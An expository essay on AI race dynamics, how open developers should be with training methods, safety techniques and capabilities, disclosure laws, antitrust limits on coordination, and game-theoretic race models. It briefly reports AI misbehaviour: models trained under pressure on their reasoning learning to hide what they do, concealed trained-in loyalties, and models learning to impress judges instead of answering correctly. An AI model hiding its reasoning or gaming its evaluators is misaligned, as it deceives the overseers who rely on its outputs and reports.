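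But if the leader refused, the laggard wouldn't stay at three discoveries for long, because it would go back to racing and make its own. It would also cause accidents, and it might win. The pact spares the leader both dangers. The laggard gives up its chance of winning but gets a steady supply of tested technology without paying for research.

Paying the laggard to stay out of the race can fail, though it might seem simpler. If the leader makes a single payment, the laggard can take the money and keep racing. Regular payments can fail too, because the leader keeps learning while the laggard stands still. Eventually the laggard is so far behind that it would not race even without the money, so the leader stops paying. The laggard anticipates this and plans to start racing shortly before the payments end. The leader then has no reason to make the last payment before the laggard starts racing,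 and the same reasoning rules out every earlier payment.

Sharing knowledge avoids this problem by keeping the laggard close enough to go back to racing, so the leader has to keep its promise. Stafford and Trager find that this advantage matters most when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is far away. Cash works better in some other cases, including some where sharing knowledge fails.

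Whether either state wants the pact can depend on the size of the gap. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, both accept it if the leader is two discoveries ahead. If the leader is only one ahead, the laggard has a good enough chance of winning that it prefers to race. If the leader is three or more ahead, it is so likely to win that it prefers to keep its discoveries to itself.

This narrow range depends on how valuable ordinary discoveries are and how much damage accidents do. If ordinary discoveries bring little benefit, a developer that is far enough behind gives up on its own. If accidents do enough damage, the leader will share even with a developer that is very far behind, to stop it from experimenting. If ordinary discoveries are too valuable, no deal is possible, whatever the gap.

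A larger prize can make the pact easier to reach. When Stafford and Trager reduced the penalty for losing from 4 to 1 in the same example, the laggard was willing to give up whatever the gap between them, but the leader no longer feared losing enough to share anything.

The pact can also survive some cheating. A laggard might do research in secret, but an accident could expose it, and the research may not be worth doing if transformative AI is many discoveries away. If the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, the leader can share one at fixed intervals. This arrangement can still fail through bad luck, because a leader that finds nothing new may run out of discoveries to share and appear to be cheating.

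Stafford and Trager do not model spending on safety, although they expect a pact to reduce the pressure to cut corners. Once the laggard stops racing, the leader can take as long as it likes over safety work, though it may not choose to. The laggard must also accept that the leader will get transformative AI first, which a government that fears its rival may refuse to do. In one scenario in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), China threatens war and the United States, rather than China, has to slow down. China might also receive the previous generation of American models or a share of the economic gains.

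In the model, a leader has a reason not to publish everything, because a follower that can already read the leader's methods, whether published or leaked, has no need to promise restraint in return for them. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a study of possible agreements between the United States and China, models a follower that is six months behind and initially gets 81% of its progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader. Such a follower already receives much of what a pact would offer. If the leader could cut off that knowledge, it would have more to offer in a deal, but it would also have less to fear from the follower and so less reason to make one.

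### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. States without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them in return for a promise of access to civilian nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that these states are not building bombs and helps them run their reactors safely.

By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty should ban transfers of weapons technology. Other states, some of which could have built a bomb within a few years, objected to a permanent division between countries that were allowed nuclear weapons and countries that were not. The superpowers revised the draft from 1967, and the final treaty committed its members to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and information for peaceful uses.

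Stafford and Trager think this case fits the middle-sized gap in their model. Some states were close enough to a bomb to worry the superpowers, but most were far enough away to find help with nuclear energy more attractive than building one. In 1963, President Kennedy warned of a large increase in the number of nuclear states within a decade. Today nine states have nuclear weapons, although about 40 countries have the ability to build them.

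The treaty may not be the only reason states went without the bomb, since many also relied on the protection of a nuclear-armed ally. The historian Dane Swango doubts that the treaty was a trade of technology for restraint. Swango argues that when the United States ratified it, the country was not committed to helping states that gave up the bomb, and it did share technology with some that stayed outside the treaty. Stafford and Trager reply that whatever the United States intended, the other states would not have accepted the treaty without the promise of help with civilian nuclear technology.

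A more serious worry is that civilian nuclear assistance spreads the knowledge needed for weapons. The superpowers began sharing nuclear technology in the 1950s, before the IAEA's safeguards existed, according to the Watson Institute's *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* (2019). The recipients included France and China, both of which later built the bomb. Stafford and Trager also cite several studies that found that countries receiving this assistance were more likely to seek nuclear weapons and eventually to get them.

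Some of those countries may have sought assistance because they already wanted a bomb, so the studies do not show how much the help itself contributed. One of the studies also found that countries which joined the treaty were less likely to start a weapons programme. After India's nuclear test in 1974, most major suppliers began to require recipients to join non-proliferation agreements, and the political scientist Rebecca Davis Gibbons found that this persuaded some states to join the treaty. Help with conditions has a better record than help without them, which counts against simply publishing AI methods and hoping that rivals will respond with restraint.

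An AI version of the treaty would need knowledge that is valuable to the laggard but brings it little closer to the dangerous system. Such knowledge may be hard to find, because AI researchers look for methods that work on many kinds of problem. Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date. That would give the laggard plenty it still wanted if the lead were several years, but a laggard only a few months behind would already know most of the research old enough to share safely.

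## Disclosing some things and not others, or early and not late

A developer can share some of its knowledge and keep the rest without a treaty. It could publish its safety techniques, its plans and what its systems can do, but keep its training methods secret. It could also publish its methods while AI is weak and stop before the systems become dangerous. Either approach might bring some of the benefits of openness and still leave a careful leader the time it needs for safety work.

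### Bostrom's verdict on each kind of disclosure

Bostrom was most confident about sharing safety techniques. He thought this "seems unambiguously good", as long as developers did not reveal too much else in the process. Nobody knows who will build the first dangerous system, so it helps if every contender knows how to control one. He also wanted developers to warn one another about risks and to let outside researchers work on safety.

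He generally welcomed openness about goals and governance too. If people know what each developer intends, they can support the ones whose goals they share. Rivals who expect to gain from a developer's success also have less reason to cut corners to beat it. But this works only if outsiders can tell whether the stated goals are real, since any developer can publish attractive principles.

His verdict on disclosing capabilities was mixed. If people can see what AI can do and how fast it is improving, they can plan for it and put more money into safety when the danger is greatest. But in some race models, developers take more risks when they can see how strong their rivals are.

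Disclosure can also change who controls AI. Bostrom expected openness about capabilities to make nationalization more likely, because a government that knows which company is close to a breakthrough knows when and where to step in. He expected published code to make nationalization less likely, because more groups in more countries could then build similar systems and no government could take over all of them. Whether nationalization would be an improvement depends on who would control AI otherwise.

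A developer might avoid some of these effects by choosing whom it tells. Some people would rather inform experts and officials than start a public argument like the one in Europe over genetically modified crops. Others think the decisions are too important to leave to programmers, executives and officials, who have interests of their own.

Bostrom objected mainly to publishing algorithms and source code near the end of a race, when a careful leader may need to pause. He treated training data much like code, with the added problem of privacy, but noted that many datasets suit only one application and would do little for research in general. That is less true of the text collections used to train today's language models, because they improve performance on nearly every task.

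### Whether developers can separate them

These verdicts are useful only if a developer can disclose one kind of information without revealing another. Krakovna's *Clopen AI* (2016) divides information about AI into strategic, such as goals and forecasts, and technical, such as papers, data and code. She thought papers and data were less dangerous to share than code, because rebuilding a working system from a paper alone is hard. AI systems that write code have probably reduced that difference since.

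Krakovna also suggested splitting the code. A developer could publish the objective function, which defines the system's goal, and withhold the part that makes the system good at achieving it. The public could then check whether the goal reflected society's values without learning how to build the system.

Disclosing the training objective without the method is harder with today's models, because the objective is a valuable part of the method. Developers train these models with rewards on very many tasks, and a rival would learn a lot from seeing the tasks and how the developer scores them. Competitors learn little about training from a document like Claude's constitution, but readers can't use it to check what the training rewarded.

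In its *AI 2040 transparency plan*, the AI Futures Project worries that a company or government could train a hidden loyalty into a model and easily conceal it if outsiders saw only part of the training process. The group proposes publishing nearly all of that process. A developer that wants to disclose its goals but not its methods would need to let auditors whom the public trusts examine those methods.

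Training from human feedback shows how safety and capability can overlap. People choose the better of two answers from a model. Developers train a second model to predict these choices, then use its predictions as the reward for training the first. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early version in 2017, and some of them hoped it would be a first step towards controlling much more capable systems.

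The technique also made language models far more useful. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Later that year the company used human feedback to train ChatGPT, and competitors rushed to invest in similar products.

Defenders of the research argue that it did little to speed up the race. Training a model to copy good answers worked nearly as well, and ChatGPT owed much of its popularity to being easy to use. Companies also had strong commercial reasons to develop the technique themselves. But if they would soon have developed it anyway, publishing it also did less for safety. The better defence may be that researchers needed a working version to study its faults, such as a model learning to impress the people who judge it instead of giving correct answers.

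Publishing a technique like this shortens the leader's lead, but it also shortens the time rivals need to make their own systems safe. Publication might therefore be worthwhile even if it left the leader too little time to finish its safety work, but only if rivals used the technique to make their systems safer and not just more attractive to customers.

Developers may also do less safety research if they have to publish all of it. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* warns that a company might avoid studying its models' misbehaviour if it could not keep embarrassing results to itself, and might prefer research that makes it look responsible. The plan still favours full openness. But its warning also applies to narrower policies, because a company that must publish every dangerous result it finds has a reason to search less thoroughly.

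### What rivals learn from a capability report

Rivals learn little about how to train a model from a test score alone. They learn more from a report that shows where the model improved and what the developer changed. For instance, a large gain in mathematics but not in writing suggests that the developer found a way to train on problems with checkable answers.

When OpenAI announced its o1 model in September 2024, it said that o1 improved with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think before answering, and it published charts of both effects. It did not publish the training recipe, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users. About two months later, DeepSeek released a preview of a model that reasoned in a similar way, and it released R1 in January 2025.

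DeepSeek was already working on reinforcement learning, so outsiders can't tell how much time the announcement saved it. But learning which research direction works can save a lot of time. If there are ten possible directions, each takes a month to test, and only one works, a researcher who tests them in random order will need five and a half months on average to find it. A rival's announcement could cut that to one month, even if it included no code.

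A developer could reduce this effect by reporting what its model can do without explaining how it improved the model. That is enough for most safety purposes. An official who wants to know whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon needs the test results and test conditions. The official doesn't need a chart of how performance grew with each kind of training, which mostly helps researchers and investors.

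Some safety questions concern training itself. According to Planned Obsolescence, many companies have said they intend not to put too much training pressure on their models' written reasoning. The worry is that a model trained to produce reasoning that looks good may learn to hide what it is really doing. Several companies have also reported training on this reasoning by accident. To assess such a report, outsiders need to know something about the method, such as how much of the training the mistake affected. But these details help competitors very little, because they describe a mistake to avoid.

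The categories overlap most when a safety technique also improves the product, or when a developer explains why its model got better. They overlap much less for accidents, dangerous abilities and plans to hold back. Under a policy of selective disclosure, a company would have to sort individual facts, and it would have a commercial interest in calling many of them secrets.

### The near-term case for publishing methods

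Bostrom thought almost any increase in openness was desirable in the short run. One company can use an algorithm without leaving less of it for others, so publishing it lets more people benefit at little extra cost. He expected the immediate gain to be small because researchers had already published so much. The gain would probably be larger now that the leading companies publish little.

Openness may also speed up research. Scientists at different companies repeat less of one another's work and need not negotiate over patents before using an idea. Bostrom saw faster progress as good in this period because people would benefit from AI sooner. For example, road accidents were killing about 1.2 million people a year, and self-driving vehicles might eventually prevent most of those deaths. He acknowledged dangers such as autonomous weapons and better surveillance, but judged that the benefits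 would probably outweigh them.

Companies pay for research partly because they expect to profit from keeping the results to themselves. If everyone can copy an idea cheaply, more people benefit from it today, but companies may spend less on finding the next one. Economists have long recognized this trade-off, which they associate with Joseph Schumpeter.

Some reasons to invest would remain. Companies do original research partly to build the skills they need to understand other people's discoveries. They can also profit from a published idea if they own something it makes more valuable. Bostrom's example is a mining company that finds a better way to extract ore. Even if its competitors copy the technique, the company can use it on its own deposits. An AI company with large data centres is in a similar position, because a better algorithm raises the value of its chips even when everyone has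 the algorithm.

The effect on investment also depends on whether companies are forced to publish or choose to. If a law or strong social norm forces every company to publish, all of them can expect lower profits from new ideas, and Bostrom could not say whether progress would speed up or slow down. If one company publishes by choice, its competitors can still keep their own discoveries secret, so they lose less of their reason to invest. Bostrom's best guess was that this would speed up progress, especially if the company published theory or better ways of doing research. But he cited an economic model by Gilles Saint-Paul in which free innovations can displace so much commercial research that growth slows.

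A slowdown might be welcome to someone worried about dangerous AI, because faster progress leaves less time to learn how to control advanced systems. Bostrom thought openness might make this worse. Safety researchers already shared much of their work, so a general move towards openness would speed up capability research more than safety research. Safety work may also be harder to divide among many people. But he thought these effects were fairly weak, since more openness would probably change the overall speed of progress only modestly.

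The stronger reason for favoring openness early but not late is that it brings competitors closer together. That does little harm when the worst result of a rushed release is a bad product, but it matters much more once the leading developer needs time to make a dangerous system safe.

### People now alive and future generations

Bostrom's long-term verdict also depends on how much weight people alive today get relative to future generations. Almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, so if advanced AI could greatly extend life, each year of delay would mean that many people die before they could benefit. Someone who cares mainly about people now alive therefore has a reason to favour speed, and so openness, while someone who gives future generations equal weight will care much more about avoiding a catastrophe that would prevent them from ever existing.

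A simple calculation shows how far apart these views are. Suppose that advanced AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone alive when it arrives, and otherwise saves them all. If 1% of people die each year, about 0.5% of those now alive would die during a six-month delay. For people now alive, that delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from 10% to about 9.5%. Almost 10% of them would die during a ten-year delay, so it would have to remove nearly all of the risk.

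The two views therefore disagree much more about decades of delay than about a six-month pause. Someone who cares only about people now alive could still want a careful leader to have time for testing, if the testing did much good. Someone who counts future generations equally would accept a ten-year delay for a far smaller reduction in risk than the first person would require, because many more lives would be lost to extinction than to the delay.

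Bostrom thought people now alive might also prefer a close race because it makes it less likely that one group will keep all the benefits. A future civilization could have such vast resources that even a small share would give a person nearly everything they wanted. Getting a small share instead of nothing would therefore matter far more to that person than getting a large share instead of a small one. They might accept some extra danger to avoid getting nothing, but someone concerned with the whole future would find that trade much less attractive.

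Earlier AI might also benefit present and future people by helping to prevent other disasters, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. But in the near term, AI could increase some of those dangers.

### Open now, closed later

If advanced AI is far off, a developer might get the near-term benefits of openness without the later danger. Whatever it publishes today would have spread anyway by the final stage of the race, so Bostrom thought even people who oppose openness at the end might support it at the beginning. Suppose a secret method would take twelve months to reach rivals, through leaks or their own research. Publishing it three years before the final stage would give them nothing extra by that stage, but publishing it nine months before would give them a method they would otherwise have lacked.

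But rivals may keep some of what they gain during those twelve months. If the method lets them do research 20% faster, they will have made 2.4 months of extra progress by the time the secret would have come out. If the leader's speed stays the same, its lead will be 2.4 months shorter from then on. With a 5% speed-up, its lead would shrink by less than three weeks.

This matters more as AI does more AI research, because a method that produces a better model also produces a better research assistant, which a rival can use to find the next method. Anthropic's decision in June 2026 to limit Claude's advice on training frontier models fits this concern. But rivals whose AI systems are good at research may also rediscover secrets sooner, which would make secrecy less valuable. If a secret would last only three months, publishing it would shorten the leader's lead by about 0.6 months, assuming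 the same 20% speed-up.

A developer that keeps the option to stop publishing cannot make rivals a binding promise of a share in the benefits. It also has to decide when to stop. If it waits for clear evidence of danger, it may already have published the crucial method, but if it stops early, it loses years of benefits and outside criticism. Competitors would also notice the silence and might conclude that it was close to a breakthrough. The developer could avoid this signal by stopping on a date announced years before, but it would have to guess the right date.

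Bostrom raised the possibility that it is easier to go from closed to open than the reverse. This is clearly true of a single method, because a company can publish a withheld method later but cannot make a published one secret again. It is less clear for a company as a whole, because secrecy attracts investors who expect the company to protect its methods and who may resist a later change.

By 2026 the leading developers had stopped publishing their training methods, mostly years earlier and for reasons that included competition. Bostrom's early period of openness is therefore largely over for current methods, but developers can still publish old ones. OpenAI could release the training recipe for GPT-4, its 2023 model, with little effect on anyone's lead, since its competitors have built better models. Researchers could use the recipe to study how an important model came to behave as it did.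 They would learn much less from it about the systems that worry people now, and waiting until publication no longer threatens the leader's position also makes it less useful for outside scrutiny.

### What developers must disclose

A careful company that volunteers information may help its rivals and get nothing back. A law can require every company to disclose the same things. The main American laws do this for safety information but not for training methods.

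California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, is the model for much of this. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists four main duties for developers covered by the law: publishing a framework for managing risks from frontier models, publishing a report before offering a new model to others, sending assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and reporting critical safety incidents. Some of these duties apply only to large developers. The assessments cover risks from models that a company uses internally, so officials may learn of a danger before the public or a competitor does.

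The published report can contain little detail. According to the law firm ZwillGen, every developer must give details such as the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and say whether outside evaluators took part. A developer can meet these duties with a system card and may remove trade secrets from it. The law does not require a training recipe, which a developer could probably remove as a trade secret anyway.

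The public learns even less about incidents. Large developers must report one within 15 days, or sooner if people are in imminent danger, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but California may pass them to the federal government. This is a form of the targeted disclosure that Bostrom described, because officials can learn of an accident without competitors learning how the system works.

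The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*, the text of SB 53, mentions a separate state requirement that developers of generative AI available to Californians post documentation about the data they used to train it. This comes closer to disclosing training methods, but a description of the data does not explain how a company filtered it or trained on it.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, follows much the same pattern. Large developers will have to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours, but they will not have to publish their training methods.

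The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. Under Annex XI, the documentation must describe the training process and techniques, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the model is designed to optimize, and the computing power used. Officials must protect trade secrets. The public gets only a much less detailed summary of training content.

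This arrangement achieves part of what Krakovna wanted, with disclosure to a regulator instead of the public. Officials can check what a developer was training its model to do, and competitors cannot copy it. But the Office has to know what to ask for and have enough experts to understand the answer, and independent researchers cannot point out what it missed.

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. The accord relies on voluntary promises. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of protection. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use. An internal team and an outside auditor should each check that this monitoring works, and an independent board committee should make sure the company fixes any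 problems.

An auditor who examines controls during training may need to see how the company trains its models, so the Accord could give outsiders more knowledge of training methods without making those methods public. But the Accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

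The government has kept some of its own rules private as well. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from the AI policy advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), asked Trump to publish the voluntary framework behind a June executive order, which provides for confidential federal review of frontier models. Companies have good reason to show officials secrets that they would not show competitors, but that is not a reason to hide the review procedure. People cannot judge whether officials ask the right questions without knowing what they ask.

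### Antitrust limits on safety talks

These rules don't settle what competing companies may tell one another in private. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against anticompetitive agreements, prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrain trade unreasonably. A company can normally decide on its own to delay a model or publish a safety technique, but if several companies agree to delay their models, a court may treat that as an agreement to limit what customers can buy. Private plaintiffs who win such a case can collect three times their losses.

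Talks about safety techniques carry relatively little antitrust risk, because companies can compare ways of testing for dangerous abilities or warn one another about a security flaw without discussing prices or products. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act also gives joint research some protection. Courts must weigh a qualifying project's benefits against its harm to competition, and companies that notify the government can be sued only for actual losses.

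Sharing plans is legally riskier. If a company privately told its rivals that it intended to pause for three months, and they slowed down too, a court could treat this as evidence of an agreement. Yet a leading company may need assurance that its rivals will slow down before it is willing to pause. Antitrust law therefore leaves companies freest to exchange the information that Bostrom considered safest to share, but makes it risky for them to coordinate their plans, which might do more to relieve the pressure to race.

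Companies have some ways around this. Each can publish its own conditions for pausing, as several do in their safety policies, and let the others decide how to respond. They can also lobby together for a law requiring them all to wait. Before starting a joint project, they can ask the Justice Department whether it would object, although a favourable answer would not prevent private lawsuits.

The companies that signed the White House Accord also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, as Mascellino reports. Presidential approval does not exempt those meetings from antitrust law. In a 1940 case about oil prices, the Supreme Court said that the oil companies would have had no immunity even if federal officials had known of their programme and tacitly approved it. The AI companies can probably use their meetings to agree on how to test a model, but they would risk breaking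 antitrust law if they agreed on how long to wait before training the next one, unless a law allowed it.

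## What race models say about knowing a rival's strength

Companies that compare test results learn how strong their rivals are, which could make them more careful or less. A developer that finds itself far ahead has time for more testing, but one that finds a rival equally strong may skip some. Armstrong and colleagues built a small mathematical model of this choice, first circulated in 2013, and found that teams take the fewest risks when they know nobody's strength, including their own. This result helps to explain why Bostrom, a co-author, had mixed views about disclosing capabilities.

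### A race in which caution costs points

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and µ (mu), with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses its level of safety, s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete precautions. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. A team with a capability of 1.5 that takes complete precautions scores 0.5, so it loses to a team with a capability of 0.9 and a safety level of 0.3, which scores 0.6.

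Only the winner's AI matters. It works as intended with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is enmity. If e is 0, a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

The size of µ determines how much skill counts compared with caution. Dropping every precaution adds one point to a team's score. If µ is 10, one point rarely changes who wins, so teams have little reason to take the risk. If µ is 0.1, the team that takes the fewest precautions usually wins, however skilled the others are.

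Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. Every team may dislike this outcome. For example, two teams might both be better off if both were careful, but each could gain by taking fewer precautions while the other stayed careful. Real teams might reach an equilibrium gradually, as each reduces its precautions a little in response to the others.

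In equilibrium, a team's expected gain from lowering its safety by a tiny amount, d, equals its expected loss. The gain comes from a slightly higher chance of winning. Winning instead of an equally careful rival is worth s × e to the team, because the AI works with probability s either way and the team values its own success e more than the rival's. The loss comes from cases where the team would have won anyway, so the cut only makes its AI more dangerous. This loss is d times the team's chance of winning.

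### What the teams know

If teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, all n teams choose the same safety level, s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety level by d, its chance of winning rises by d/µ. The team gains s × e × d/µ and loses d/n, and these balance when s = µ/(en). If µ is at least en, teams take complete precautions and the chance of disaster is zero. Otherwise, the chance is 1 − µ/(en). A company would normally know something about its own ability, but Armstrong and colleagues thought this case was close to the AI research of the time, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was or which approach would solve it.

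Now suppose each team knows only its own capability, x. With two teams, the chance that the rival is weaker is x/µ, so cutting safety by d brings a loss of d × x/µ. The gain is harder to work out, because stronger teams now choose more safety. If safety rises by s′ for each extra point of capability, the score rises by only 1 − s′, so a team that cuts safety by d overtakes rivals who are up to d/(1 − s′) stronger. Balancing gain and loss gives s × e = x(1 − s′), so s = x/(1 + e). For n teams, s = x/(en − e + 1), again with a maximum of 1.

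In the model, strong teams can be careful because they expect to win anyway, while weak teams take risks, much as participants who were behind did in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). The strongest team still wins, so the winner is reckless only when every team is weak. The chance of disaster is 1 − nµ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) if µ is no greater than en − e + 1, and (en − e + 1)^n/((n + 1)µ^n) if µ is greater.

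When everyone's capability is public, only the two strongest teams matter. If the leader has safety s and a capability advantage of a, the second team must set its own safety just below s − a to overtake it. Winning is then worth about s − a to the second team, while losing is worth (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between teams. The second team has no reason to overtake if s − a ≤ (1 − e)s, or equivalently if s ≤ a/e. The leader therefore sets its safety at a/e, up to a maximum of 1. With an advantage of 0.3, the leader accepts a 70% chance of disaster if enmity is 1, and a 40% chance if enmity is 0.5.

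Averaged over all the advantages that chance could produce, the risk is 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) if µ is no greater than e. If µ is greater than e, some leaders are far enough ahead to take complete precautions, and the risk is 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) + (µ − e)^(n+1)/(e(n + 1)µ^n). The extra term accounts for the fact that safety cannot exceed 1.

For two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Spread of capability (µ) | Enmity (e) | Teams know nothing | Teams know only themselves | Teams know everyone |
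|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.23 |

In every row, the race is safest when teams know neither their own strength nor their rival's, and most of the added risk comes from teams learning their own. Learning the rival's strength as well adds no risk in the first row, adds nine percentage points in the second, and makes the race safer in the third. No policy could keep a company ignorant of its own abilities, so the last two columns are the relevant ones for disclosure, and comparing them gives no general reason, in the model, to avoid openness.

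In the model, openness about capabilities increases risk when µ is large. If teams know only their own capability, the race is dangerous when all of them are weak, which becomes very unlikely as µ grows, whereas if capabilities are public, it is dangerous when the top two teams are close, which remains fairly common. At µ = 10 and full enmity, two teams run a 1.3% risk if each knows only its own capability, and a risk of nearly 10% if each also knows the other's.

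### Publishing methods is a different change

In this model, "information" means knowledge of teams' capabilities. Learning a rival's capability does not show a team how to raise its own. The finding that information can be dangerous therefore applies to openness about capabilities, not to publishing algorithms.

Publishing methods would change the capabilities themselves. If a published method helps weaker teams more than the strongest team, a smaller µ represents this best. Only differences between scores matter, so raising the lowest possible capability from 0 to 1, while the highest stays at 2, has the same effect as cutting µ from 2 to 1. With two teams and full enmity, that raises the risk from 42% to 67% if capabilities are public, and from 33% to 67% if each team knows only its own capability. This matches Bostrom's case for withholding methods.

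Publication might also lower enmity. Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technologies or discoveries, along with joint projects and common aims, as ways to build trust between groups. In their formula for public capabilities, risk depends on the spread µ and enmity e only through the ratio µ/e, so halving enmity exactly offsets halving the spread. The risk is therefore 0.42 in both the second and third rows of the table.

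By this calculation, publishing methods makes the race safer only if it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it reduces the spread. If a published method cut a leader's nine-month lead to five months, and the spread shrank in the same proportion, enmity would have to fall by about 44% to keep the race as safe as before. Publishing an algorithm seems unlikely to reduce enmity that much on its own.

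The offset also depends on capabilities being public. If each team knows only its own capability, halving both µ and enmity (e) raises the risk from 33% to 56%. If µ fell from 2 to 1, enmity would have to fall almost to zero to keep the risk at 33%. A company that published its methods but hid its test results would therefore need much more goodwill in return than one that published both.

Publishing safety techniques lowers the risk, while a smaller spread in capability raises it. Suppose a technique halves the performance a team gives up for each unit of safety, so that its score is c − s/2. Ranking teams by c − s/2 gives the same order as ranking them by 2c − s, so if every team adopts the technique, the race is the same as one with µ doubled. If µ starts at 1, with full enmity and public capabilities, the risk for two teams falls from 67% to 42%. This supports Bostrom's confidence in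 sharing safety work. A technique that helped with both safety and capability, as training from human feedback did, could halve both the performance given up for safety and the spread, which would leave the risk unchanged.

Publication may also let more teams compete. With µ and e both at 1 and capabilities public, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 67% to 83%. But when each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can make a race safer, because it becomes less likely that all of them are weak. At µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

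### When everyone publishes everything at once

As µ approaches zero, teams become identical and the chance of disaster in the formulas approaches 100% if enmity is high. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about labs with identical knowledge.

In Gan's model, each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on capability research, while the share it devotes to safety is fixed. Faster research improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize but increases the risk of a catastrophe that would hit every lab. If all the labs publish their capability findings immediately, they advance together, so none can get ahead by working faster. Each lab's research also speeds up all the others, so each has to take account of all the danger its work adds. Together, these two effects slow the labs to the pace they would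 have chosen jointly.

In Gan's illustrative calculation, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field, with a 75% risk of catastrophe along the way. At the coordinated pace, they would take 69 months, with a 6% risk. These figures depend on assumptions about how quickly safety research reduces the danger, and Gan does not offer them as forecasts.

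Which race model is the better guide depends on how developers can still compete once they all have the same methods. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team can still win by skipping precautions. Gan rules that out by holding safety effort fixed. Real companies could skip precautions, for example by releasing an AI model after two weeks of testing when a rival with the same algorithm takes two months.

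Gan also requires publication to be complete and immediate. A lab that publishes its findings late has a head start until then, and any research kept private gives labs a reason to race again. Gan leaves out foreign rivals who read the findings. These conditions are closer to the AI Futures Project's proposed treaty, under which auditors would enforce openness, than to anything a single company could do. A company that publishes one paper while its rivals publish nothing narrows the gap between developers but doesn't end the race.

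### Adding luck

Armstrong and colleagues said their advice depended on their results holding in more realistic models. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Trager tested this by dropping the assumption that the competitor with the highest score always wins, since luck in research sometimes lets a weaker competitor finish first.

In their model, two states compete, and each state's performance, k, is its capability minus its safety. State 1 wins with probability exp(mk₁)/(exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)), which economists call a logistic contest. The number m, called decisiveness, sets how much an advantage in performance raises a state's chance of winning. At m = 0, each state has a 50% chance whatever its performance. An advantage of 0.1 gives a state a 62% chance of winning at m = 5, 73% at m = 10 and 99% at m = 50. As m grows without limit, the results approach those of the original model.

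Luck makes the greatest difference to rivals who know they are equal. In the original model, such rivals drop every precaution because neither has a lead it can give up for safety. In a logistic contest, a state that cuts its safety by a tiny amount d raises its chance of winning by only md/4. It gains s × e × md/4 from the cut and loses d/2, because each state wins half the time. The gain and loss balance at a safety level of s = 2/(em), capped at 1. At full enmity (e = 1), equal rivals take complete precautions if m is 2 or less, half precautions at m = 4, and a fifth of full precautions at m = 10.

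If the race involves enough luck, a developer may not cut corners even after learning that its rival is level with it. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races are generally more dangerous, and that states that know nothing about capabilities still run no more risk than states that know only their own. In their model, unlike the original, public knowledge makes the race safer than private knowledge does, except when decisiveness is high.

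Two opposing effects produce this result, as the original formulas show. If two teams with µ = 2 and full enmity have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.1, a leader that knows only its own capability thinks it is weak and sets its safety at 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If it learns how far behind its rival is, it raises its safety to 0.7 and the risk falls to 30%. If the capabilities are instead 1.6 and 1.5, a leader that knows only its own capability thinks it is strong and runs a 20% risk. If it learns that its rival is just behind, the risk rises to 90%.

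Disclosing developers' strength thus makes them cut fewer corners on safety when they are unequal, but more when they are equal. Luck weakens the second effect, because cutting corners no longer guarantees that an equal rival will lose. Public knowledge of strength is therefore safer when decisiveness is moderate.

The decisiveness at which public knowledge of capabilities becomes more dangerous than private knowledge may not be very high. In an example with a capability spread of µ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, it is about m = 6. Luck still matters a good deal at that level, since a state that lowers its safety by 0.1 against an equal rival raises its chance of winning from 50% to 65%. The difference in risk can also be small at higher levels of decisiveness. With the same spread and enmity but no luck, the original formulas give a risk of about 49% whether capabilities are public or private.

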